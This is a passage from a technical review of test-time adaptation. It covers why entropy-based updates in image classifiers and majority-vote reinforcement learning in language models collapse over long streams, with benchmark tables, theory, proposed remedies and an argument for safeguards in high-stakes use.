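- **Small batches.** A few images give a poor estimate of the mean and variance, and some systems receive only one image at a time.
- **Unbalanced classes.** This is the problem described earlier for images that arrive grouped by class.

The team then compared networks with different normalisation layers. Group normalisation, like the layer normalisation in vision transformers, computes its averages within each image. The table gives accuracy on the most severe ImageNet corruptions:

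| Network | Frozen | Tent, mixed shifts | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, images in class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 13.4% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 16.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

With batch normalisation, Tent failed in all three conditions, and with single images it did no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The other networks did better, but the group-normalised network was still worse than its frozen version in every column. The vision transformer gained more than 17 points on average when images came in class order, but its accuracy fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on one type of noise and from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow.

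Batch averages therefore explain only part of the damage. To find other causes, Niu and colleagues recorded the gradients of the group-normalised network as it adapted to heavy noise. As the network began to give every image the same label, its gradients suddenly jumped and then fell almost to zero. With milder noise, the gradients stayed within a steady range and the network kept working. The fall matches the formula $-z\,p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when every prediction is confident. The team attributed the jump to a few images with very large gradients.

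The timing alone doesn't prove that those images caused the collapse, but an experiment gives some support for this explanation. When the team excluded high-entropy images, which removed some of the large gradients, average accuracy on the class-ordered stream rose from 24.6% to 31.7% for the group-normalised network and from 47.6% to 53.1% for the vision transformer. The filter also removes images with unreliable predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy rose because of fewer large gradients or fewer unreliable predictions.

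Capping the gradients was less effective. On one type of noise, a cap of 0.001 on each gradient value kept the transformer stable but left it barely better than the frozen model, while a cap of 0.005 did not prevent collapse. The right cap also depends on the network and the distribution shift. The team's method, SAR, combines the entropy filter with updates that make the model less sensitive to the large gradients that remain. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds collapse of the network's internal features to the diagnosis.

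### The test with 7.5 million images

The long-run benchmark by Press and colleagues showed how common the problem was. Earlier researchers had mostly tested methods on one stream of 750,000 images, made by joining the fifteen severe ImageNet corruptions. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so accuracy on that stream jumps up and down, which can hide a slow decline. The stream was also too short for some methods to fail.

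The new benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image and gradually replaces one with the other. To keep the difficulty constant, the team measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for each combination of corruptions and severities, for a total of more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose sequences of these combinations that kept the accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each difficulty level has nine runs, covering three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions. A run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates at a batch size of 64.

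Besides Tent, CoTTA and EATA, the comparison included several other methods. RPL trains on a teacher's pseudo-labels with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. SLR uses a loss similar to entropy and rewards even use of the classes. CPL uses meta-learning to choose its loss. ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the frozen weights. The team's own baseline, RDumb, runs ETA and restores the frozen weights every 1,000 updates. Mean accuracy with a ResNet-50 was as follows:

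| Method | Earlier benchmark | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| RPL | 21.8% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| SLR | 12.4% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| CPL | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
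| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent differs from recomputed statistics only in its entropy updates. On the easy level, those updates turned a gain of 8.5 points over the frozen model into a loss of 30.2 points. Recomputed statistics carry nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors cannot accumulate.

CoTTA and ETA both have features meant to control bad updates. They beat the frozen model on the earlier benchmark but collapsed on at least part of CCC. Of the earlier methods that update weights, only EATA outperformed the frozen ResNet-50 at every level of CCC, and it did worse than the frozen model when tested on a vision transformer.

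RDumb did best in every column. Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, roughly 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes a short period of poor predictions but prevents a much longer decline. The exact interval between resets made little difference. Accuracy on those corruptions was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000.

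However, resetting did not always improve on the frozen model. On the hard level, a Swin transformer (another type of image network) scored 9.3% when frozen and 8.0% with RDumb.

Models can also avoid collapse without resets. Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million images from corrupted CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and saw no collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha found none on CIFAR-10 for Tent, EATA or recomputed statistics, though their stream had only 256 batches. Hoang and colleagues, however, found severe harm from EATA on CIFAR-10, where its error rose from 81.6% to 89.4% over 20 passes, about twice the frozen model's. Their stream was much longer than the 256-batch one and grouped images by class. Stability on CIFAR-10 with well-mixed classes is therefore weak evidence of stability on a stream with 1,000 classes or one in which similar images arrive together.

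### Results on the same benchmark in 2026

Newer methods have raised the best scores on CCC, but many still fail on it. Lim and colleagues reran a range of methods with a ResNet-50, including these:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| RoTTA | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| CMF | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |
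| ETA with periodic resets (RDumb) | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |

On the hard level, six of the ten methods tested without any added reset scheme were less accurate than a frozen model, which was right only 1.3% of the time. CMF, which combines the adapted weights with a slowly changing copy of the original ones, did well on the easy and medium levels but collapsed on the hard one. The problem remained with a stronger network, a vision transformer. On that network, a 2025 method called REM reached 66.2% accuracy on the easy level, against 54.9% for the frozen model, but 11.0% on the hard level, against 14.8%.

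Fixed resets are no longer the best approach. ROID beats RDumb at all three levels without any resets, and adding resets to ROID improves its results on the hard level but slightly worsens them on the other two. A newer rule by Lim and colleagues, which resets only some layers when the predictions become too concentrated, brought ROID to 22.2% on the hard level.

Other 2026 methods give smaller gains. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports better results than RDumb on the easy level (51.2%) and the medium level (40.7%), but slightly worse results on the hard level (9.4% against 9.6%). *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (2026), which keeps a small set of synthetic reference images with the model, reaches 15.5% on the hard level, compared with 13.2% for ROID, and 34.7% on average, compared with 33.6%.

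Differences of a few points between papers mean little on this benchmark. RDumb's scores in the 2026 rerun are within a point of the originals, but EATA's score on the hard level is 0.8% in the rerun and 8.7% in the original. The original team had changed how EATA computes its penalty, using images from the test stream instead of clean ones, which may account for some of the gap. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its copy of the hard data gives results about 7 points worse than the data Lim and colleagues used. Results also vary about ten times as much between runs on the hard level as on the other levels.

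All these CCC tests supply images in batches, which averages out some of the errors in individual updates. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) studies systems that receive one image at a time and keep no past images, so each update depends on a single prediction. In this setting, both SAR and RDumb still collapsed occasionally.

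## Language models that learn from their own majority answers

A language model can also produce its own pseudo-labels. If it solves the same maths problem many times, its answers vary, and the most common one is usually a better guess than a single attempt. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo et al., 2025) trains the model on the problems it has to solve, using the most common answer to each as the target. On problems where the model is usually wrong, this training makes the wrong answer more common.

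### One round of training

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure and its usual settings:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution, and take the most common one as the pseudo-label.
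3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Using 32 of the solutions, update the weights so that rewarded solutions become more probable.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new solutions and a new majority.

Suppose 40% of the solutions to a problem end in the wrong answer 12, 30% end in the right answer 15, and the rest are scattered over other wrong answers. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward (0.4) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.49). Solutions ending in 12 then score +1.22 and all the others score −0.82, so the correct solutions get the same penalty as the scattered wrong ones. If every solution gives the same answer, all the scores are zero and the problem no longer contributes to the update, so it can't correct the model if that answer is wrong.

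### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated rounds lead. They assume that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved in that round. The ideal update has an exact formula. It multiplies the probability of every majority solution by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer has share $p$, its new share is

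$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the wrong majority in the example goes from 0.4 to (0.4 × 2.718)/(0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6) = 0.64. Further rounds continue the trend:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Other wrong answers | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

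The right answer disappears as fast as the minority wrong answers do. If the 40% majority answer had been right, it would have risen to 93% by the same arithmetic.

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every step, that share converges to 100%. The model then gives only the answer that was most common at the start. They call this sharpening, because it strengthens a preference the model already had. They extend the analysis to other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, including rewards for low entropy. Tent also lowers entropy, in image classifiers.

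The first condition requires many samples, since a vote among a few solutions can change by chance. The table shows the largest change each round could make. A real update takes one gradient step and covers only part of that distance, so the majority answer gains less than shown. The KL penalty slows each round but doesn't keep the model near the frozen model, because it penalizes distance from the latest model. If it always penalized distance from the frozen model instead, the ideal share in this example would stay at 64%.

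### Early gains, then collapse

To see whether real training follows this course, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with the correct answers and once with majority votes. They then tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers. With more training, agreement with the majority kept rising while test accuracy fell.

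The team tried to prevent this by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the KL penalty. Performance eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The comparison covered five rewards, which failed in different ways:

- **Slow decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty, a reward for next-word probabilities that are far from uniform, deteriorated most slowly. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
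- **Very short solutions.** One reward was the probability of the whole solution. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have 0.003%. The model learned to write too little.
- **Repetition.** Two rewards measured low entropy averaged over the tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average, so the model padded its solutions with it.

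An operator could detect the last two failures from the text alone. A slow shift towards wrong answers leaves no such visible trace.

The team also trained the model on 25 problems separately, for 100 passes each, rewarding low entropy instead of majority agreement. The model's answer without random sampling changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. In the two runs that improved, the sampled solution with the highest reward was usually correct during training, so the model already tended to favor the right answer.

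The starting model strongly affects how soon collapse comes. Under majority voting, almost none of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were correct by step 200, while more than 80% were still correct for a related model that had already learned from worked solutions. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. He and colleagues suggest using the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. An operator would need labels to run this test, though they describe it as label-free, because reward accuracy compares the rewards with ones based on the correct answers.

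A rise and fall like this can also have causes other than wrong pseudo-labels. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with rewards from an automatic grader. In one run, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation, in which the model narrows onto brittle habits that happened to earn rewards. Reliable grading, which removes the problem of wrong labels, may therefore not be enough to prevent collapse.

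### Small sets of problems

He and colleagues argue that TTRL is still safe for its original purpose, adapting to a small set of test problems. They trained the same Qwen3 model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 or fewer problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. In three repeated runs, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

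Too many passes over the same problems can't explain the difference. In 600 steps, the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the 512-problem set and just over once in the largest. The team attributes the difference to small sets changing the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

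A harsher test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy improved on two other sets of competition problems. "Safe" here means that the model didn't lose its general ability. It still got the 32 problems wrong, and it gave the same wrong answers more consistently.

An earlier experiment gives some support to the idea that training on wrong answers can help on other problems. The team trained the model on each of six problems whose highest-reward solutions were mostly wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. However, both had also become right when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to improve.

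Results from other models show that size alone doesn't decide the outcome. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL with five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Two of them collapsed on AIME 2025, a school competition with 30 problems, but both had started below 1% accuracy, so their scores could fall by less than one percentage point. RENT, which rewards low entropy, provides a stronger counterexample. Two models trained with it collapsed on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC, an easier contest with 83. They had started at about 7% on AIME and 18% to 34% on AMC.

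Training on larger sets can also be stable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, TTRL improved all five models in about 625 steps, although He and colleagues had seen collapse with 512 problems in 600 steps. The models started at 40% to 74% accuracy on MATH-500, so many of the majority answers were probably right. On a set of 1,351 maths questions, TTRL raised the accuracy of two models, lowered it for two others (in one case from 39.5% to 10.9%) and made the fifth collapse. The limit of 128 problems was found with one model and one training set, so an operator can't assume it holds for others.

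### Why many problems can collapse together

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why adding problems would make training less stable. It also doesn't explain the extreme form of collapse, in which the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that the problems share.

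Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each, "+" and "−". Problem $i$ has a logit $z_i$, and the probability of "+" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$. With three samples per problem and a majority vote, the average push on the logit is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive when "+" is ahead and negative when "−" is ahead, so the model's answers to each problem move towards the current majority answer, as in the sharpening theorem.

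The problems are linked because each logit has two parts, $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. The first part, $u_i$, belongs to one problem. The second, $v$, is a shared direction, meaning anything in the network that moves all the answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly it affects each problem. On average, training with step size $\eta$ changes each logit at the rate

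$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. A problem's own parameter learns only when that problem comes up, which happens less often as $N$ grows. The shared parameter learns from every problem, so its speed doesn't depend on $N$.

Suppose half the problems lean towards "+" with logit 0.5 and half towards "−" with logit −0.5. The pushes cancel, and the shared bias does not change. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the "+" problems, now at 0.6, push upwards with strength 0.067, and the "−" problems, now at −0.4, push downwards with strength 0.047. The average push is now upwards, so the shared bias grows.

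If the problems start at ±2 instead, the same disturbance dies out, because the "+" problems, at 2.1, push upwards with strength 0.076, while the "−" problems, at −1.9, push downwards with strength 0.084. Training switches from amplifying any shared bias to shrinking it at a logit of ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.32, which corresponds to a probability of 79%. Ding calls the range below this the unstable window.

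The result is a race. Each problem becomes more confident and leaves the window, but takes longer to do so when there are more problems, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. If the bias grows enough, it reverses the problems that prefer the other answer. For problems with initial logit $a$, the critical number of problems is

$$N_c = \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

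Here $F^* = 0.0962$ is the push at the edge of the window, and $\Lambda_c$ is the critical amplification, about 2.6 in Ding's simulations. The scale is logarithmic, so at 2.6 a small shared bias grows about thirteenfold before the problems leave the window.

With an initial logit of 0.5 and a coupling of 0.1, $F(a)$ is 0.0576 and the logarithm is 0.514. The critical number is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506 problems. Simulations with these settings gave 536. The fitted value of $\Lambda_c$ ranged from 2.1 to 3.6 across simulations, which would put the critical number between about 410 and 700 problems.

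The threshold depends strongly on the coupling and initial confidence. Halving the coupling to 0.05 raises the calculated threshold to about 2,000 problems. In the simulations, raising the initial logit from 0.15 to 1.1 moved the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740, and models that started outside the window never collapsed. Batch size mattered much less, with a sixteenfold increase only about doubling the threshold.

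The coupling of 0.1 is a chosen value, and nobody has measured the coupling in the language model that He and colleagues trained. The apparent match between a figure near 500 and their results therefore depends on that choice. Ding also didn't test any pretrained language models.

Ding tested the theory on a small transformer that computes whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back made it collapse. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse in a trained network.

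The theory was much less useful for predicting which networks would fail. Forecasts based on a network's initial state matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. They also underestimated the risk of collapse. One network began with almost no problems in the unstable window, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. This is partly because training changes how strongly the problems affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed.

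Ding also tried a remedy that rewards a balanced mix of answers across the batch. In the simple model, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. The transformer kept a balance between the two answers, but it sorted the problems by a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy fell to chance. A varied mix of answers therefore does not prove that a model is still solving the problems.

### Sampling error and wrong majorities

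The majority answer can be wrong for two reasons that need different remedies. The model may prefer the right answer overall while a small sample happens to favour another one. Or the model may prefer a wrong answer, in which case the vote reports its preference accurately. Wang and colleagues separate the two in a model with two possible answers. The table gives the chance that the majority vote is wrong, depending on how often a single solution is right:

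| Solutions sampled | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

Sampling more solutions reduces the error only when the model already favours the right answer; otherwise it makes a wrong label more likely. The team proves that the chance of the majority answer disagreeing with the model's true preference is at most $e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$, where $m$ is the number of solutions and $\rho$ is the probability that each is right. This bound is loose. For 65 solutions and $\rho$ = 0.6, it gives 27%, while the actual chance is 5%.

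The same team's method, PC-Dr.DPO, deals with sampling error. It trains on pairs of solutions, one with the selected answer and one without, and makes more cautious updates on problems where the vote is split. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. With one 3-billion-parameter model, adjusting the updates according to how split the vote was raised accuracy on AMC from 42.0% to 45.8%.

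PC-Dr.DPO treats a large wrong majority as reliable, so it applies little extra caution to it. It collapsed in the same two AIME 2025 cases as TTRL. In one, the share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose towards 100% while almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct. Without outside information, the two kinds of error can look identical.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each solution's vote by the model's confidence. Its method, SCOPE, scores how concentrated the next-token probabilities are at each step of a solution and uses the average as the weight. An answer reached by two solutions with weight 1.6 would beat one reached by three solutions with weight 1, by 3.2 to 3.0. SCOPE also gives different groups of solutions their own pseudo-labels, which keeps more answers under consideration.

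SCOPE beat TTRL in 15 of 16 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 22.5%. Weighting votes by confidence can therefore recover some correct minority answers, but the confidence comes from the same model as the votes. If the model is most confident in its wrong solutions, the weighting reinforces the error.

### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, adds evidence from outside the model. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, typically five.

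Suppose that, of 100 solutions to the earlier problem, 40 give the wrong answer and 30 give the right one. If 15 of the right solutions and 5 of the wrong ones pass the check, the right answer gets 15 + 15 × 5 = 90 votes and the wrong one gets 35 + 5 × 5 = 60, so the pseudo-label is correct. If 15 of the wrong solutions pass instead of 5, the wrong answer wins by 100 votes to 90.

The 1.5-billion-parameter checker used in most experiments often made such mistakes, and only about 73% of its verdicts were correct. Giving verified solutions extra weight worked better than discarding every unverified one, because a strict filter also removes correct solutions. A checker with only 0.5 billion parameters could make the pseudo-labels less stable than those from a plain vote. Because the program comes from the solution it checks, the method is better suited to catching arithmetic slips than misread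 questions.

Liao and colleagues report better results than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though average gains were only 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The score reached only 16.7% when the model being trained also did the checking, so most of that gain depended on a separate checker. With two other models, self-checking worked almost as well as a separate checker.

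An exact tool can make a much larger difference. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, T³RL translated each solution into formal constraints and checked them with a solver. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%. This only works for questions whose answers a tool can check, which excludes much of what people ask language models.

The same study includes a safer method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Taking a majority vote over 16 solutions from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave 19.2% on AIME 2024, better than a single answer from the TTRL-trained model. Adding tool checks to the vote gave 20.8%, the same as T³RL. On MATH-500, however, T³RL reached 74.6% and the checked vote only 65.5%. Voting also uses about 61,000 tokens per question, or 96,000 with tool checks, compared with 1,630 for a trained model. For a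 small number of difficult questions, the extra computation may be worthwhile to avoid a lasting change to the model.

### Detecting when correct answers disappear

A correct minority answer is only useful while the model still produces it. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training to see when correct answers disappear. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. On problems that ended up wrong or much less accurate, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the final third of training. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still recover, the correct-answer extinction window.

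The proposed warning sign is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It can be computed without labels. The flip rate rose while several answers were competing, then fell as the model settled on its answers, and test accuracy dropped only afterwards. On the same model and benchmark, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it fell.

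A falling flip rate can't show whether the model has settled on a right or a wrong answer. The team tries to identify dangerous cases by recording whether a problem's answers ever competed. But a problem whose answers competed before the model settled on the right one would have the same record as a dangerous case.

Across three models and two benchmarks, Lin and colleagues classified 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the figures were 53.8% and 0.2%, even though overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These numbers are hard to reconcile because the degraded problems reportedly lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average, which would lower the overall average by about 34 points, and no other large group of problems gained. The team may have measured overall accuracy and the losses on degraded problems using different samples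 or starting points. Some hidden damage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to training:

- It reduces rewards on problems whose majority answer keeps changing. (This is the rule in the method's equations. The abstract describes the opposite, smaller updates as the flip rate falls.)
- While the majority is unstable, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The right answer in the earlier example, with 30%, would qualify.
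- It skips some updates on problems where the answers once competed and the model now strongly favours one.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard averaged 45.5% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for TTRL. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than three problems. On the Llama model, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%, although SCOPE had slightly higher average accuracy (29.6% compared with 29.2%).

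The method works best when the model starts with an accuracy of about 30% to 70%. When accuracy is near zero, there are too few correct answers to preserve, so the method offers little protection where the majority answer is least trustworthy. Its thresholds also need tuning for each dataset, and thresholds that help on one dataset can lower accuracy on another. Without labelled problems from the new setting, an operator would have no direct way to tell whether the thresholds had helped or lowered accuracy.

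## Why high-stakes use calls for limits, uncertainty checks and stability checks

The results so far don't rule out adaptation in a hospital or a car. They do show that a method can help on one stream and fail on another, often without a visible sign. The argument for adapting with safeguards, instead of adapting freely or not at all, has four premises:

1. Without labels, a system cannot directly see the errors its updates cause. It therefore needs uncertainty checks, which look for indirect signs that an update is unsafe.
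2. In continual adaptation, a bad update affects later inputs. This supports limits on each update, and stability checks that catch a decline early.
3. In high-stakes use, an avoidable harm can outweigh a missed gain. This supports leaving the model alone when the benefit of adapting is doubtful.
4. The frozen model is a tested reference. A system that keeps a copy can undo an adaptation that fails a stability check.

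Niu and colleagues draw similar requirements from the theory of adaptation: informative signals, controlled updates and ways to detect harmful shifts. *StableSleep* (2025), which sorts sleep recordings into stages, has a simple version of all three. It adapts only the normalisation layers, skips an update when the recent average entropy is outside a set range, and resets when a test detects drift.

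### Errors the system cannot see

Without labels, a system often judges its updates by its own confidence. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten medical segmentation networks, each moved to a new dataset. One selection rule compared the frozen network with several adapted versions and chose the one with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions. It replaced nine of the ten frozen networks, and five of the replacements were worse. Mean Dice fell from 0.483 to 0.460.

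A stricter rule also used a vision-language model to compare the old and new outlines, and accepted an update only when the signals agreed. It accepted two updates, both beneficial, and raised mean Dice to 0.502. It also rejected some updates that would have brought large gains, including one that would have raised Dice on liver scans from 0.089 to 0.385.

Labels are sometimes available, however. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be compared with actual demand a day later. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) gives the example of TAFAS, a forecasting method that adapts using the true values that have arrived so far. An operator can also pay for a few labels. PORTAL, a controller by Zhang and colleagues, uses each label to compare all the available versions of a model, then chooses one for the batch. On the PACS stream grouped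 by class, where one adaptation more than halved accuracy, PORTAL used the labels to avoid that loss, but its accuracy of 51.28% was only 0.4 points above the frozen model's.

A late label reveals a harmful update only after the system has used it. Late labels can also be unrepresentative. A hospital may get biopsy results mainly for patients whose scans the model flagged, and so learn little about the tumours it missed. Zhang and colleagues show what such a bias does. Let $\Delta$ be the better model's true advantage in accuracy, $b$ the bias in the labelled sample, $m$ the number of labels and $\sigma$ the spread of individual comparisons. The probability of choosing the worse model is

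$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta + b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the true advantage is 2 percentage points, the bias is −3 points and the spread is 30 points. With 100 labels, the probability of a wrong choice is 63%. With 2,500 labels it is 95%, because the extra labels make the operator more certain of the wrong answer.

Delayed or scarce labels therefore only weaken the first premise, because after an update the system still depends on indirect signals until a trustworthy label arrives.

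### Bad updates that carry over

If a continual system accepts an update that raises its error rate by $\delta$ and handles $n$ more cases before a reset, it makes about $\delta n$ extra errors, or more if the first bad update leads to others. In a hospital that reads 200 scans a day, a rise of half a percentage point leads to 0.005 × 200 × 30 = 30 extra errors in a month without a reset. If a limit halves the effect of the update and a stability check catches the problem within a week, the total falls to at most 3.5. Uncertainty checks reduce the number of bad updates the system accepts.

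Episodic adaptation is a simpler solution because it restarts from the frozen model for every case, so $n$ is always 1. It is also easier to test because, with fixed settings and no randomness, its output depends only on the current input. Engineers can therefore test the whole procedure on labelled cases before deployment, as they would test a frozen model. A continual system's output also depends on every earlier input and their order, so engineers may learn little from a test on one stream about how the system will behave on another.

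This is a good reason to prefer episodic adaptation where it works well enough, but episodic adaptation doesn't protect the current case. The heart-scan study described earlier used it, and results on most cases still got slightly worse. An episodic system therefore has little need for resets, but it still needs limits and a way to recognise cases where it shouldn't adapt.

### How much worse must a new error be?

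Suppose adaptation corrects 8 of the frozen model's errors in every 1,000 cases and causes 4 new ones. Count the benefit of each corrected error as 1 and the cost of each new error as $k$. The net benefit is

$$8 - 4k$$

which is zero at $k = 2$. Adaptation loses if a new error is more than twice as bad as a corrected one is good.

An uncertainty check changes the calculation if it blocks harmful adaptations more often than useful ones. The table compares a check that blocks half the new errors and a quarter of the corrections with one that blocks half of each:

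| Rule | Errors corrected | New errors | Net benefit, $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adapt | 8 | 4 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Selective check | 6 | 2 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| Unselective check | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Never adapt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selective check raises the break-even point from 2 to 3, while the unselective check leaves it at 2 and halves both the gains and the losses. When all errors are equally bad, neither check improves on always adapting.

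New errors can be worse than old ones if they are of a different kind. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whichever model missed it, but if the 8 corrected errors are false alarms that would each have led to a repeat scan, and the 4 new ones are missed tumours, $k$ is probably far above 2. If adaptation instead removes missed tumours and adds false alarms, $k$ is well below 1, and refusing to adapt is the dangerous choice. Staff may also have learned where the frozen model tends to fail and check those cases themselves, but they have no such experience of the new errors. Overall accuracy can't show whether the new errors are worse, because it counts every error equally.

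The counts of 8 corrections and 4 new errors would be uncertain. Even if adaptation were as likely to cause an error as to correct one, at least 8 of the 12 changed cases would be corrections about 19% of the time. A labelled test of 1,000 cases is therefore too small to show that adaptation helps.

The zeros in the bottom row of the table mean only that the frozen model's errors stay as they are, not that the model is safe, and those errors can be numerous. In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested frozen segmentation networks on data from other institutions. Dice scores fell from 0.895 to 0.660 for livers in CT scans and from 0.722 to 0.481 for thyroid nodules in ultrasound. Because refusing to adapt can also harm people, the third premise doesn't justify a general ban on adaptation. We should instead weigh the errors that adaptation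 introduces against those that remain without it, and ask for stronger evidence where new errors would be especially harmful.

### Returning to the frozen model

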